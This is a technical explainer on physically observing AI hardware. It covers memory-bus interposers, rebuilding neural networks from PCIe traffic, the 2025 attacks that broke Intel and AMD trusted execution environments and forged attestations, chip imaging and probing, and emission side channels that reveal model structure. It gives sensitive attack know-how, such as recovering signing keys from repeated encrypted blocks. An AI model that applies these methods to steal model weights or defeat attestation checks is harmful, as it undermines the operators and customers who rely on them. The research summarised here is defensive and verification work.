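Probing a wire between two chips gives the bits themselves, so the analyst needs no leakage model and no averaging. Power analysis, by contrast, takes thousands of traces because the data affects the signal only faintly. The analyst still has to reach the wire, capture data as fast as the wire carries it, work out what the captured bits mean and, on recent servers, deal with encryption.

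### What crosses a memory bus

A server keeps most of its working data in DRAM, memory chips on removable modules that plug into the motherboard. The wires between the processor and a module, called the memory bus, carry commands, addresses and data. DRAM stores bits in grids. To read data, the processor sends one command to open a row and another to read from a column, and the contents come back on the data wires. In DDR5, the current generation of server memory, one channel has 32 data wires, not counting those for error correction, and each request moves 16 bits over every wire. That makes 512 bits, or 64 bytes, the unit in which the processor's caches store data.

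Engineers tap this traffic with an interposer, a board that sits between the memory module and its slot. The interposer passes the signals on and sends a copy to a logic analyser, which records each read and write with its address and contents.

Turning that list into a record of what a program did takes more work. The processor spreads addresses over the memory modules according to an unpublished scheme, which Georgia Tech's researchers had to work out on recent Intel servers. The operating system decides where in memory each piece of a program's data goes. Much of the program's activity never reaches the bus, because the processor keeps recently used data in its caches and goes to memory only for data they do not hold. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues list this caching as one of the main obstacles to such measurements.

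Lee and colleagues recovered detailed patterns of a program's memory use from the addresses alone, which remain unencrypted even on servers that encrypt the data. If a program checks the spelling of a document by looking up each word in a table, for example, the sequence of addresses largely reveals the text, because each word has its own place in the table.

### Rebuilding a neural network from PCIe traffic

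The link between an ordinary processor and a GPU carries more information than a list of addresses, because the processor uses it to tell the GPU what to do. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this. Its motivating case was a company that sells a trained network inside a device, such as a surveillance camera, and charges the customer a licence fee. The customer owns the hardware and can reach the PCIe link inside it, which at the time carried data unencrypted.

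The researchers recorded traffic on the link with a protocol analyser, which is like a logic analyser but also decodes the link's packet format. Processing one image produced between one and four million packets of the main type they studied. Only 1% to 2% of all captured packets were useful, many arrived out of order, and NVIDIA had not published the format of the commands inside the packets.

They solved this much as an analyst builds templates for a power measurement. On their own machine, they ran networks whose design they knew and noted which small GPU program carried out each type of layer. When they then recorded an unknown network, the programs it launched identified its layers, and the values passed to each program gave the layer's dimensions. The commands that transferred the weights did not always state how many there were, so the researchers calculated the number. A convolution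 layer, which slides small filters over an image, has

weights = filter width × filter height × input channels × output channels

A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 73,728 weights, so the analyst knows how many numbers to take from the recording.

Zhu and colleagues rebuilt three image classifiers, the largest with 15 million weights, on each of three NVIDIA graphics cards. Each reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes of processing and matched the original's accuracy exactly on 10,000 test images. The rebuilt networks differed from the originals only in treating some operations as separate layers and in lacking dropout layers, which switch off random parts of a network during training and do nothing afterwards.

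The main limit was the analyser's memory, which could hold 4 GB of traffic in each direction. One version of the largest classifier, with about 500 MB of weights, generated slightly more than 4 GB. The researchers suggested using an analyser with 64 GB of memory or capturing the network in parts. A modern model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte before any packet overhead. An analyser can also miss the weights by starting late. If they all fit in the GPU's own memory, they cross the link once, when the program loads them, and a later recording contains only inputs, commands and results.

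### Encrypted links

Zhu and colleagues named encrypting the PCIe link as the first possible defence, but noted that ordinary GPUs of the time could not do it. NVIDIA has since added the feature to its data-centre chips. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations all support confidential computing, a set of hardware features meant to prevent even whoever runs the machine from reading or altering data. Customers choose which workloads to protect, so the GPUs can also run without these protections.

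Encrypting a link is fairly easy. The two chips establish a shared secret key, and each counts the packets sent. The sender uses the count in the encryption, so the same data looks different each time it crosses. It also attaches a short check value to each packet so the receiver can detect packets that someone has altered or resent. An analyser on an encrypted link records unreadable data, but it can still show how much traffic passes and when.

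In 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus among these chips, including the whole NVLink network. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that other software on the machine cannot read. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. These descriptions of the product come from NVIDIA, and outsiders find them hard to check because the design is closed.

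On a rack running in this mode, a recording like the one in *Hermes* would no longer give the network away.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Memory is harder to encrypt well than a link. Confidential computing depends on encrypting memory, because a server's memory modules hold its customers' data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel sells two TEEs. SGX protects part of one program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

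The customer relies on attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of its identity and state, including the software it has loaded. It signs with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and the customer can check the signature remotely before sending any data.

In a technical paper on its server processors, Intel (2026) explains that data stays unencrypted inside the chip, including in the caches. An encryption engine sits on the path to the external memory buses and scrambles everything that leaves. It uses a standard method called AES-XTS, which handles 16 bytes at a time:

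C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the original block, C is the encrypted block that crosses the bus, ⊕ is XOR and E is AES encryption with a secret key. T is the tweak, which the engine calculates by encrypting the block's physical address with a second key. Because of the tweak, the same value is encrypted differently at different addresses.

The formula does not change over time, however, so if a program writes the same 16 bytes to the same address twice, the same scrambled block crosses the bus twice. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. An observer cannot unscramble the block, but she can recognise it when it appears again.

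When a block can hold only a few values, an observer can read it by recognizing repeated encrypted blocks, without decrypting them. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at some address, padded with zeros, so that only two encrypted blocks ever appear there. An observer who sees one of them while she knows the answer can read every later answer. If she can make the machine store values of her choice at that address, she can record the encrypted block for each possible value and look up the blocks she sees later. This fails for unpredictable data, because a 16-byte block has 2¹²⁸ possible values.

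Encryption software often handles the kind of data that makes such a list work. A common way of signing a message begins with a fresh random number, k, which must stay secret. The program then multiplies a fixed, public starting point by k. To save time, it splits k into short pieces and looks up a precomputed result for each. If the pieces are 4 bits long, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. Running the same instructions for each k does not protect k, because each looked-up entry still has one of only 16 values. Matching an encrypted block against a list of those 16 values reveals 4 bits of k, and 64 matches reveal all of it.

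The private key then follows by algebra. A signature on a message consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s = (z + r·d) / k

where z is a number computed from the message, d is the private key and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. Anyone who knows k can solve for d. One signature is therefore enough.

### Three attacks in 2025

Three research projects published in the autumn of 2025 put these weaknesses to use on real servers:

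| Attack | Memory | What the interposer did | Hardware cost | Protections broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Only observed | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Altered signals | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Only observed | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the key that a server uses to sign SGX attestations. With that key, an attacker can falsely attest that a program runs under SGX protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, reports that the attack takes under 45 minutes. The team tested the consequences on four blockchain networks that depend on SGX. They used a forged attestation to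 join the test version of Secret Network, which keeps its users' transactions private, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that changes the signals so that two different addresses lead to the same memory cells, which researchers call aliasing. The processor applies its access rules to addresses, so if a protected address and an unprotected one share the same cells, ordinary software can copy the encrypted contents through the unprotected address and put them back later. The processor then decrypts the old contents as if they were current. Intel confirms that the method let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will.

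*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025), an earlier and simpler attack from the same line of research, used about $10 of equipment and one-time physical access to the memory module to create aliases and break AMD's attestation. The manufacturers responded by checking for aliases when the server starts, but the Battering RAM interposer creates its aliases after that check, while the server is running. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on both attacks, describes this as defeating the firmware defences that followed BadRAM.

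TEE.fail extended the passive method to DDR5 and to the newest server processors. The usual argument for ignoring such attacks had been that they were too expensive. The Georgia Tech team cites only one published cost estimate, about $170,000, from Lee and colleagues' work on the memory bus. The team built a working setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000 and says a hobbyist could do the same.

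The cheap instrument could record only one memory channel. Intel's servers enable SGX and TDX only with at least eight memory modules installed, which gives 16 channels. The researchers therefore modified the operating system so that the data they wanted went to the module they were watching. They also used their control of the machine to make the protected program fetch that data from memory, instead of from the caches, when the analyser was ready.

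This requirement limits who can use the method. A technician who secretly installed an interposer in someone else's server, without control of its operating system, would record about a sixteenth of the traffic and could not choose which part. The company that runs the server has both physical access and control of the operating system. Confidential computing already assumes that the operating system may be hostile, so the only extra capability TEE.fail assumes is physical contact with the bus.

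The team extracted Intel's attestation key from a server that had every security update and that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted. With the key, they could sign any statement in the name of SGX or TDX. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They also attacked Secret Network again, this time by taking a private key directly from protected memory, which would work even if Intel protected its attestation key perfectly.

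AMD's newest server chips have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the rest of the machine's software, to stop that software from comparing encrypted blocks. The feature has no effect on an interposer, and the researchers extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of these chips. The virtual machine was signing with OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, using code written to resist timing measurements.

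For AI, the most important result concerns NVIDIA. A customer who wants to run a model on a protected GPU has to check two attestations, one from the processor that hosts her virtual machine and one from the GPU. TEE.fail forged the first and took the second from a different computer, whose GPU really was in its protected mode. Two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running software under TDX, accepted the pair, although the researchers' workloads ran with no protection. One of the applications was an interface to a language model. The GPU's attestation was genuine, and TEE.fail did not take any key from the GPU. The attack worked because only the processor's attestation linked the GPU to that machine.

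### Should confidential computing protect against the operator?

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but they hold that the attacks fall outside what the technology promises. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited its own 2021 paper, which stated that AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of security flaws. After the Georgia Tech team extended the method to DDR5, Intel listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected but did not change its position. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

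The researchers respond that the exclusion does not match how people use the technology. Server TEEs are designed for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, yet many applications use TEEs so that their users don't have to trust the operator. The mismatch is clearest in blockchain networks, where anyone can connect a server from any location by presenting a valid attestation.

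Users of large cloud companies are better protected, since those companies guard their buildings closely. But customers of a service that runs on someone else's server usually cannot tell whether that server is in such a building. In an interview quoted in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Daniel Genkin of Georgia Tech said, "We don't know where the hardware is". KU Leuven adds that maintenance staff or a state surveillance programme could gain the necessary access even in a well-run data centre, and that the attack would leave no trace.

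The manufacturers documented the exclusion years before the attacks, and a cloud company that tampered with its own servers would risk its business. But the exclusion covers attacks by cloud providers, the party that much of the publicity is about. VentureBeat, for example, presents the encrypted Rubin rack as a way for customers to verify security cryptographically instead of relying on a contract with a cloud provider. That verification holds only as long as nobody at the provider attaches a probe to a vulnerable wire. An outside inspector using attestation to check an AI company's servers would face the same problem, because the company controls physical access to them.

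*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract, with software alone and no physical access, the secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server chips.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct fix is to make the encryption change with every write. Intel's original SGX, on consumer processors, did this by keeping a counter for each piece of protected memory and including it in the tweak. A link needs only one count at each end, but a memory needs a separate count for every 64-byte line, because the processor overwrites some lines far more often than others. With 8-byte counters in a simple layout, 1 TB of memory would need 125 GB of them. The counters would also sit in memory, where an attacker could restore old ones, so the processor would have to check them on each access, which takes extra reads.

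Intel dropped this design when it moved SGX to servers. The change raised the memory SGX could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB but removed protection against replayed data. The Georgia Tech team reports that Intel cannot repair existing processors with an update, because the encryption engine is fixed in hardware. Sakurai concludes in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

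A measure with less overhead is to check that data has not changed. Some Intel servers can store a tag of just under 30 bits with each 64-byte line. The processor calculates the tag from the encrypted data and its address, using a secret key. If someone alters the line or moves it to another address, the tag no longer matches and the read fails. Intel recommends this feature against attacks that use aliases, such as Battering RAM. The tags fit into space normally used for error correction, so they use no extra bandwidth but leave the memory less able to recover from ordinary faults. They do not protect against an interposer that only records traffic, because the encrypted blocks still repeat. TEE.fail worked on processor generations that offer the feature.

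Current server processors cannot change their encryption with every write, and integrity tags do not stop TEE.fail, so researchers and manufacturers have turned to proving where a machine is. An attestation identifies the chip and its software but not their location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a second signed statement from a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip in the server whose certificate comes from the cloud company. The customer checks that both statements describe the same running software on the same machine. The scheme treats the cloud company as a neutral third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack.

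Sakurai's proposal needs no second chip. Every recent server processor has a unique identification number, which appears in its attestation or in the manufacturer's certificate. An organisation that owns a set of servers signs a certificate for each number. To check a server, the customer verifies the normal attestation and then checks that its number matches the one in the organisation's certificate. This also works against an attacker with a stolen attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The attacker can forge any statement, but it will carry the number of his own machine, for which the organisation has signed no certificate. In Sakurai's tests the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, while he cites 300 to 550 milliseconds for obtaining a statement from a Trusted Platform Module.

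Other schemes also link machines to their owners, operators or locations. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel server belongs to a named owner. AMD lets registered cloud companies sign attestations with a key that identifies the company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Before adding a machine, its members must visit it or gather comparable evidence, and then vote.

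All of these schemes rely on trusting the owner of the building. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers and leaves that risk to the organisation. The schemes therefore help a customer who trusts a large cloud company and wants to be sure she is dealing with it. They would help an inspector only if someone other than the inspected company issued the certificates and someone also ensured that the servers stayed untouched. The security chips in these schemes are also connected by wires, and the Trusted Computing Group's draft *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (May 2026) describes a defence against interposers between a processor and its Trusted Platform Module.

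### Memory inside the package

An AI accelerator keeps its weights and most of its working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where none of these interposers would fit. A server's memory module plugs into a slot, where a researcher can insert a board. HBM stacks sit beside the processor on a shared slab of silicon, sealed inside the same package, and the microscopic connections between the stacks and the processor never reach the circuit board. (Chip makers also call this slab an interposer, but it is part of the product and has no socket.)

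One stack of HBM4, the memory on NVIDIA's Rubin, also has far more data wires than a DDR5 channel, 2,048 against 32. The Keysight logic analyser module with 136 inputs can take in about 68 GB a second in state mode, while Rubin's memory delivers 22 TB a second, over 300 times as much. In principle, an analyst could work from a small part of the traffic, as TEE.fail did with one of 16 channels, but she would still need electrical contact with the wires carrying it, and the package prevents that.

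De Meulemeester and Wilke list highly integrated memory like this and stronger encryption as the two principled defences against interposers. The owner cannot change or add to such memory, and the amount is limited, so AI servers still have ordinary memory as well. This ordinary memory sits outside the GPU packages, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* puts it at 1.5 TB for each CPU in that rack.

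Memory outside the GPU package can matter even when the weights never pass through it, because TEE.fail extracted the attestation key from the host processor's memory. To read the GPU's memory directly, an analyst would have to open the package and work on the silicon.

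## What can be seen inside a chip?

Chip makers often look inside a finished chip, usually to find out why it fails a test. Some of their instruments show the layout of the transistors and wires, which is the same whether the chip is running or switched off. Others record live signals, the voltages inside the chip while it runs. Security researchers use the same equipment to extract secrets from chips and to check that a factory has built the circuit its customer designed.

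### Photographing a chip through its back

The transistors lie on one face of the silicon die, under ten or more layers of metal wiring that block the view from that side. The back of the die is plain silicon. In flip-chip packaging, which GPUs and most other large processors use, the die sits with its wiring towards the circuit board, so the back faces up. Removing the heatsink, and on some chips a metal lid, exposes the back.

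Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) uses this to photograph chips through their backs with lightly modified digital cameras and infrared LEDs. The light reflects off the lowest layer of wiring, right next to the transistors. At these wavelengths the camera sensor has about a tenth of its normal sensitivity, and 0.3 mm of silicon passes about a tenth of the light, so the image is about 100 times dimmer than an ordinary photograph and needs an exposure of several seconds. The chip can stay on its circuit board and works normally afterwards.

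Each pixel in Huang's sharpest picture covers 1.13 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), which is about the limit for light of this wavelength. That is too coarse to show single logic gates. A gate is a group of transistors that carries out one logical operation, and on a 28 nm process it is about 0.8 µm tall. (Names such as "28 nm" and "5 nm" label manufacturing generations and no longer match any dimension on the chip.) NVIDIA's H100, made on a 5 nm-class process, has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² of silicon, or about 100 per square micrometre, so one such pixel would cover about 125 of them.

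The pictures do show larger structures, such as memory blocks and input/output circuits. Huang estimates that even on chips made with processes finer than 10 nm, an observer could measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns. Horvath and colleagues used an infrared picture of this kind to find the multiprocessors on their small NVIDIA chip before placing a probe.

Huang's aim was to detect hardware trojans, malicious changes hidden in a circuit. A chip can test itself, but an altered chip might contain extra circuits that fake the right answers. He suggests making the self-test's answer depend on enough of the chip's internal state that the circuits needed to fake it would be large enough to appear in the photograph. For a 28 nm chip, he estimates that a few bits of state would suffice. The method works best when the design is public, because otherwise the observer doesn't know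 what the chip should look like. It cannot detect a trojan that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon in a few transistors.

### Watching transistors switch

Infrared light also carries live signals out through the back of the chip. When a transistor switches, fast-moving electrons inside it emit faint light, which a photon emission microscope collects. The brightness depends on the voltage and on how often the transistor switches, according to a review from ASM International, an engineering society, so the image shows which parts of the chip are active. Engineers looking for a fault often see several bright spots and have to study the circuit to work out which one matters, according to *A Backside Functional OBIRCH Analysis Approach for High Precision Defect Localization*.

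The wavelength of the light limits how much detail any such microscope can show. Two points blur together when they are closer than about

d = λ / (2·NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air, NA cannot exceed 1, so light of 1,064 nm gives a resolution of about 530 nm. Engineers therefore press a small lens of silicon or a similar material against the back of the chip, which can raise NA to about 2.5 and improve the resolution to about 210 nm.

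Photon emission involves longer wavelengths, from 1,200 nm upwards, and a 2023 roadmap in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis puts its resolution limit at around 240 nm. Neighbouring transistor gates on a 5 nm-class chip are only about 50 nm apart. The light is also becoming harder to detect, because newer chips run at lower voltages and so emit weaker light at longer wavelengths.

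Laser voltage probing is the standard way for chip makers to read the signal at one point. An engineer focuses an infrared laser on a transistor through the back of the chip and measures the reflected light. The transistor's voltage changes the reflection by only a few parts per million, so she repeats the same short test many times and averages the results. She gets a waveform like an oscilloscope trace without attaching a wire. Kristofor Dickson of the chip maker NXP explains in Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2024) that engineers use these waveforms to find where a wrong value first appears and to measure how long a signal takes to travel between two points.

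On chips from about the 28 nm generation onwards, the laser spot can cover several transistors with different signals, so the recorded waveform mixes their signals. Dickson shows five recordings from a single target on a 16 nm chip. They look quite different because the laser had drifted by one pixel between them.

One proposed way to separate a fault's signal from that of neighbouring transistors works for certain faults. The engineer sets the voltage, clock frequency and temperature so that the chip passes its test about half the time. She sorts the recordings into passes and failures as they arrive, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The neighbouring transistors contribute equally to both averages, so their signals cancel out and only the fault's remains. Visible light gives a slightly sharper spot, but silicon absorbs it, so the engineer must first grind the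 die down to less than 5 µm. Dickson warns that a chip this thin can break during preparation or overheat in the test.

A chip maker can cope with mixed signals because it has the design, a simulation of the correct waveform and a test it can repeat. An outsider trying to read an unknown value usually has none of these.

Security researchers have nevertheless taken up the technique, partly because failure-analysis laboratories around the world already own the equipment, as *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) points out. One variant reads stored values even when no transistors are switching. The analyst makes the chip's supply voltage ripple at a known frequency and scans the laser across an area. The ripple alters the reflected light differently at transistors that are on than at those that are off, so the image shows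 which bits are 1 and which are 0.

Laser imaging undermines masking, a defence that splits each secret bit into random shares. Masking relies on an observer seeing only a few signals at a time, but one laser image can include every register in its field of view. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) uses this to question the standard security model for masking.

### Electron beams and ion beams

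Electrons have a much shorter wavelength than light, so an electron beam can pick out much smaller features. When the beam hits metal, it knocks other electrons loose. A wire at a higher voltage pulls some of them back, so fewer reach the detector and the wire looks darker. This lets an engineer read voltages as shades of grey. Kirby and Gu, in *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, a white paper from the instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific, put the resolution at ten times that of optical methods. That is enough to trace a fault to a few transistors, or tens of nanometres.

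During this measurement, the chip runs in a vacuum while connected to test equipment. Someone must first strip away material until the beam can reach the circuit. Cooling is difficult because there is no air to carry heat away, and an H100 consumes 700 W at full load. An engineer would normally run only a short test on part of such a chip.

A focused ion beam uses ions, usually gallium or xenon, which are much heavier than electrons and knock atoms out of whatever they hit. The beam can cut a wire a few tens of nanometres wide or, with a suitable gas, deposit a new one. The chip keeps working if the edit succeeds, so chip makers use this to test a correction on a finished chip before they pay for new manufacturing masks. An analyst can use it to bring a buried wire to the surface and record its signal with a very fine needle called a microprobe.

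Needles can also touch a single transistor directly, once an engineer has used a xenon beam to remove the wiring above it layer by layer. Kirby and Gu show a 5 nm chip stripped from its tenth metal layer down to the transistor contacts. The engineer then measures how much current the transistor passes at each voltage, which reveals whether it is faulty. The chip can never run again without its wiring, so this method gives no information about the data it used to process.

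Chips that hold secrets often have a protective metal mesh and sensors on the front. For a long time the back had no such protection, and Amini's TU Berlin thesis describes it as exposed to both optical and ion-beam attacks. *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) calls flip-chip packaging a serious security hole for this reason, and proposes burying metal wiring in the back of the chip to protect its encryption keys.

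### Reconstructing a layout

An analyst who wants the whole layout usually has to destroy the chip. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) can show individual transistors clearly, but it images only the exposed surface. The analyst therefore etches or polishes away one layer at a time, photographs each, and joins the images. Software then identifies the gates and traces the wires between them.

The result is a circuit diagram without any data, because the values in a processor's registers and caches disappear when it loses power. A perfect reconstruction of a GPU would show how NVIDIA designed it but nothing about the AI model it had been running.

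X-rays can show the layout without destroying the chip. In X-ray ptychography, a narrow beam scans the chip in overlapping spots, and a computer reconstructs the structure from the scattering patterns. Ordinary X-ray machines produce too little contrast in silicon, so the method needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Few synchrotrons exist, and Huang notes that the owner must also send the chip to one and trust everyone who handles it on the way.

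### Does the chip match its design?

Most chip designers pay another company to manufacture their chips. To check for trojans, a designer can compare SEM images of a finished chip with the design files. In 2023 Puschner and colleagues tested this method on four real chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. One team changed the design files, which creates the same mismatch as changing the silicon, and another team had to find the changes. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues later analysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026).

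The comparison relies on standard cells, the ready-made logic gates that designers place many thousands of times on a chip. In images taken from the back, each cell shows a pattern of bright dots. These are vias, the vertical connections to the wiring. Dorschel and colleagues recorded the typical positions of the vias for each type of cell. Their software then checked whether any cell on the chip fitted another type better than the one in the design file. The changes included 24 cells swapped for a different type, six on each chip:

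| Process | Cells swapped | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 swaps, and the three it missed were all on the 28 nm chip. The new method found all 24, but on the 65 nm chip it mistook thousands of bright specks in the images for vias.

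Finding all 24 is limited reassurance, because Puschner and colleagues had not chosen cells that looked alike. Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. They found five pairs with identical via patterns on the 28 nm chip and one pair each on the 90 and 40 nm chips. Most of the closest matches had opposite functions, such as a gate that passes a signal unchanged and one that inverts it. Their software cannot distinguish the identical pairs, and a sharper image of the same layer would not help.

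To show what an attacker could do with this, they altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. They tested the altered designs in simulation and did not manufacture them. A designer can prevent this attack by leaving out the ambiguous cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power by only 0.022%.

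Cells were also more similar on average at 28 nm than on the older processes, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue. No comparable public test exists for the 5 nm and 3 nm processes used for current AI chips. An inspector would also need the manufacturer's design files for those chips.

The inspection also destroys the chip, so customers can't inspect the chips they will use. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a dishonest factory could alter only part of a batch. If it altered one chip in 100 and the customer inspected ten at random, there would be a 90% chance that all ten were clean. The customer would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

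### Power wiring on the back

The optical methods all need a clear view through the back of the chip, and the newest manufacturing processes put metal there. Older chips carry both power and signals in wiring on the front, but backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back. Intel, which calls its version PowerVia, builds the transistors and signal wiring first, then polishes away nearly all the silicon on the back and adds thick metal layers for power. Power wires can take up 20% of the space on the front, so moving them leaves more room for signals. A test processor ran over 5% faster.

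Since the second half of 2025, Intel has made chips in volume that receive power from the back. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* lists server processors among them. TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's GPUs, plans to do the same with its A16 process, which is aimed first at AI and other high-performance chips. International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* reported in August 2026 that mass production would begin in the fourth quarter. In November, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) still described this as a target. NVIDIA's Rubin, made on an earlier TSMC process, receives power from the front, so infrared can still reach its transistors from the back.

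The metal blocks photon emission, laser stimulation and laser probing. Ben Sell, an Intel vice president, said in 2023 that many of the company's testing techniques "had to be redeveloped". Intel checked the new techniques by secretly putting errors in a test chip, and the engineers who examined it found them.

Electron beams are one replacement. *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration*, by Huening, Tong and colleagues at Intel and Thermo Fisher (2024), presents electron-beam work on PowerVia chips, and *Die Level Fault Isolation*, by Ke, Tsai and Lin (2025), does the same for TSMC's A16. Engineers must first remove some of the metal that blocks the beam. That metal also supplies the transistors with power, so they can open only small windows in it if the chip is to keep running.

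Heat still gets through the metal on chips with backside power. In *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025), engineers ran a repeating test on one such 2 nm chip and located the fault with a heat camera synchronised to the test. They then removed the metal to examine the fault. Some laboratories are also turning to detectors that pick up light at wavelengths of up to about 2,500 nm. These give better images of chips with backside power, but they cost more and complicate the optics, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026), a report on a meeting of 75 engineers.

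Chip makers are adopting backside power delivery for speed and efficiency, but it also puts metal on the back of the chip, where Miki and colleagues wanted it for security. An outsider with an infrared camera would see mostly power wiring. The manufacturer can still look for faults because it knows the design, can build in test features and owns the expensive equipment.

### How much of a chip one session covers

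Live techniques that can follow individual signals cover only a tiny fraction of a large AI chip in one session. A laser spot 200 nm across covers about three of the H100's transistors, so probing 1,000 separate spots would sample about 3,000 transistors, or one in 27 million.

| Technique | Finest detail | What it shows | Does the chip survive? | Coverage of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared photograph | about 1 µm | Layout | Yes | Whole die, about 125 transistors per pixel |
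| Photon emission | about 240 nm | Live activity | Usually | One small area per image at full detail |
| Laser voltage probing | about 200 nm | Live signals | Usually, if thinning succeeds | About three transistors per spot |
| Electron-beam probing | tens of nm | Live signals | It runs during the test, after invasive preparation | A small prepared area |
| Ion-beam edit and microprobe | one wire | Live signals | If the edit succeeds | A handful of wires |
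| Delayering and SEM | a few nm | Layout | No | Whole die, with weeks of imaging per layer |
| X-ray ptychography | single transistors | Layout | Yes | A small region |

The SEM figure comes from the number of pixels. At 5 nm per pixel, an image of one layer of an H100 has 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 10 million pixels a second would take 38 days to image that layer, before the analyst polished down to the next one.

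Even a coarse map of a chip takes many images. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) joined 204 frames into one overview at 20-times magnification. To avoid searching the whole chip in detail, the study varied the voltage on one of its supply lines, which made the circuits on that line stand out in the image.

Chip makers can work with such narrow coverage because they locate the fault roughly with electrical tests and diagnostic software before they use a microscope. Someone who wants to know what program the whole chip is running has no such starting point, so a power sensor or an antenna is more useful, even though it combines the activity of billions of transistors into one signal.

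## Do a chip's emissions reveal the structure of the AI model it runs?

The single signal that an antenna or current sensor records is enough to show a neural network's structure, because the chip runs the layers in order and the signal changes when one layer ends and the next begins. The structure, or architecture, includes the number of layers, the type of each, and settings such as how many filters a layer applies, but not the weights. Researchers have recovered structures this way from GPUs and a small Google accelerator, though only for networks far smaller than the largest current models.

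### Why each layer has its own pattern

A GPU normally runs each step of a network as a separate small program and finishes one before it starts the next. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) found that the chip idles briefly between steps, which makes the magnetic signal around its power cable drop sharply. Between the drops, the signal depends on the type of work. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) recorded the radiation of an RTX 2080 graphics card and found that a convolution layer starts with a burst of memory traffic and ends with a gap. A fully connected layer, which multiplies its whole input by one large matrix, gives a more even signal.

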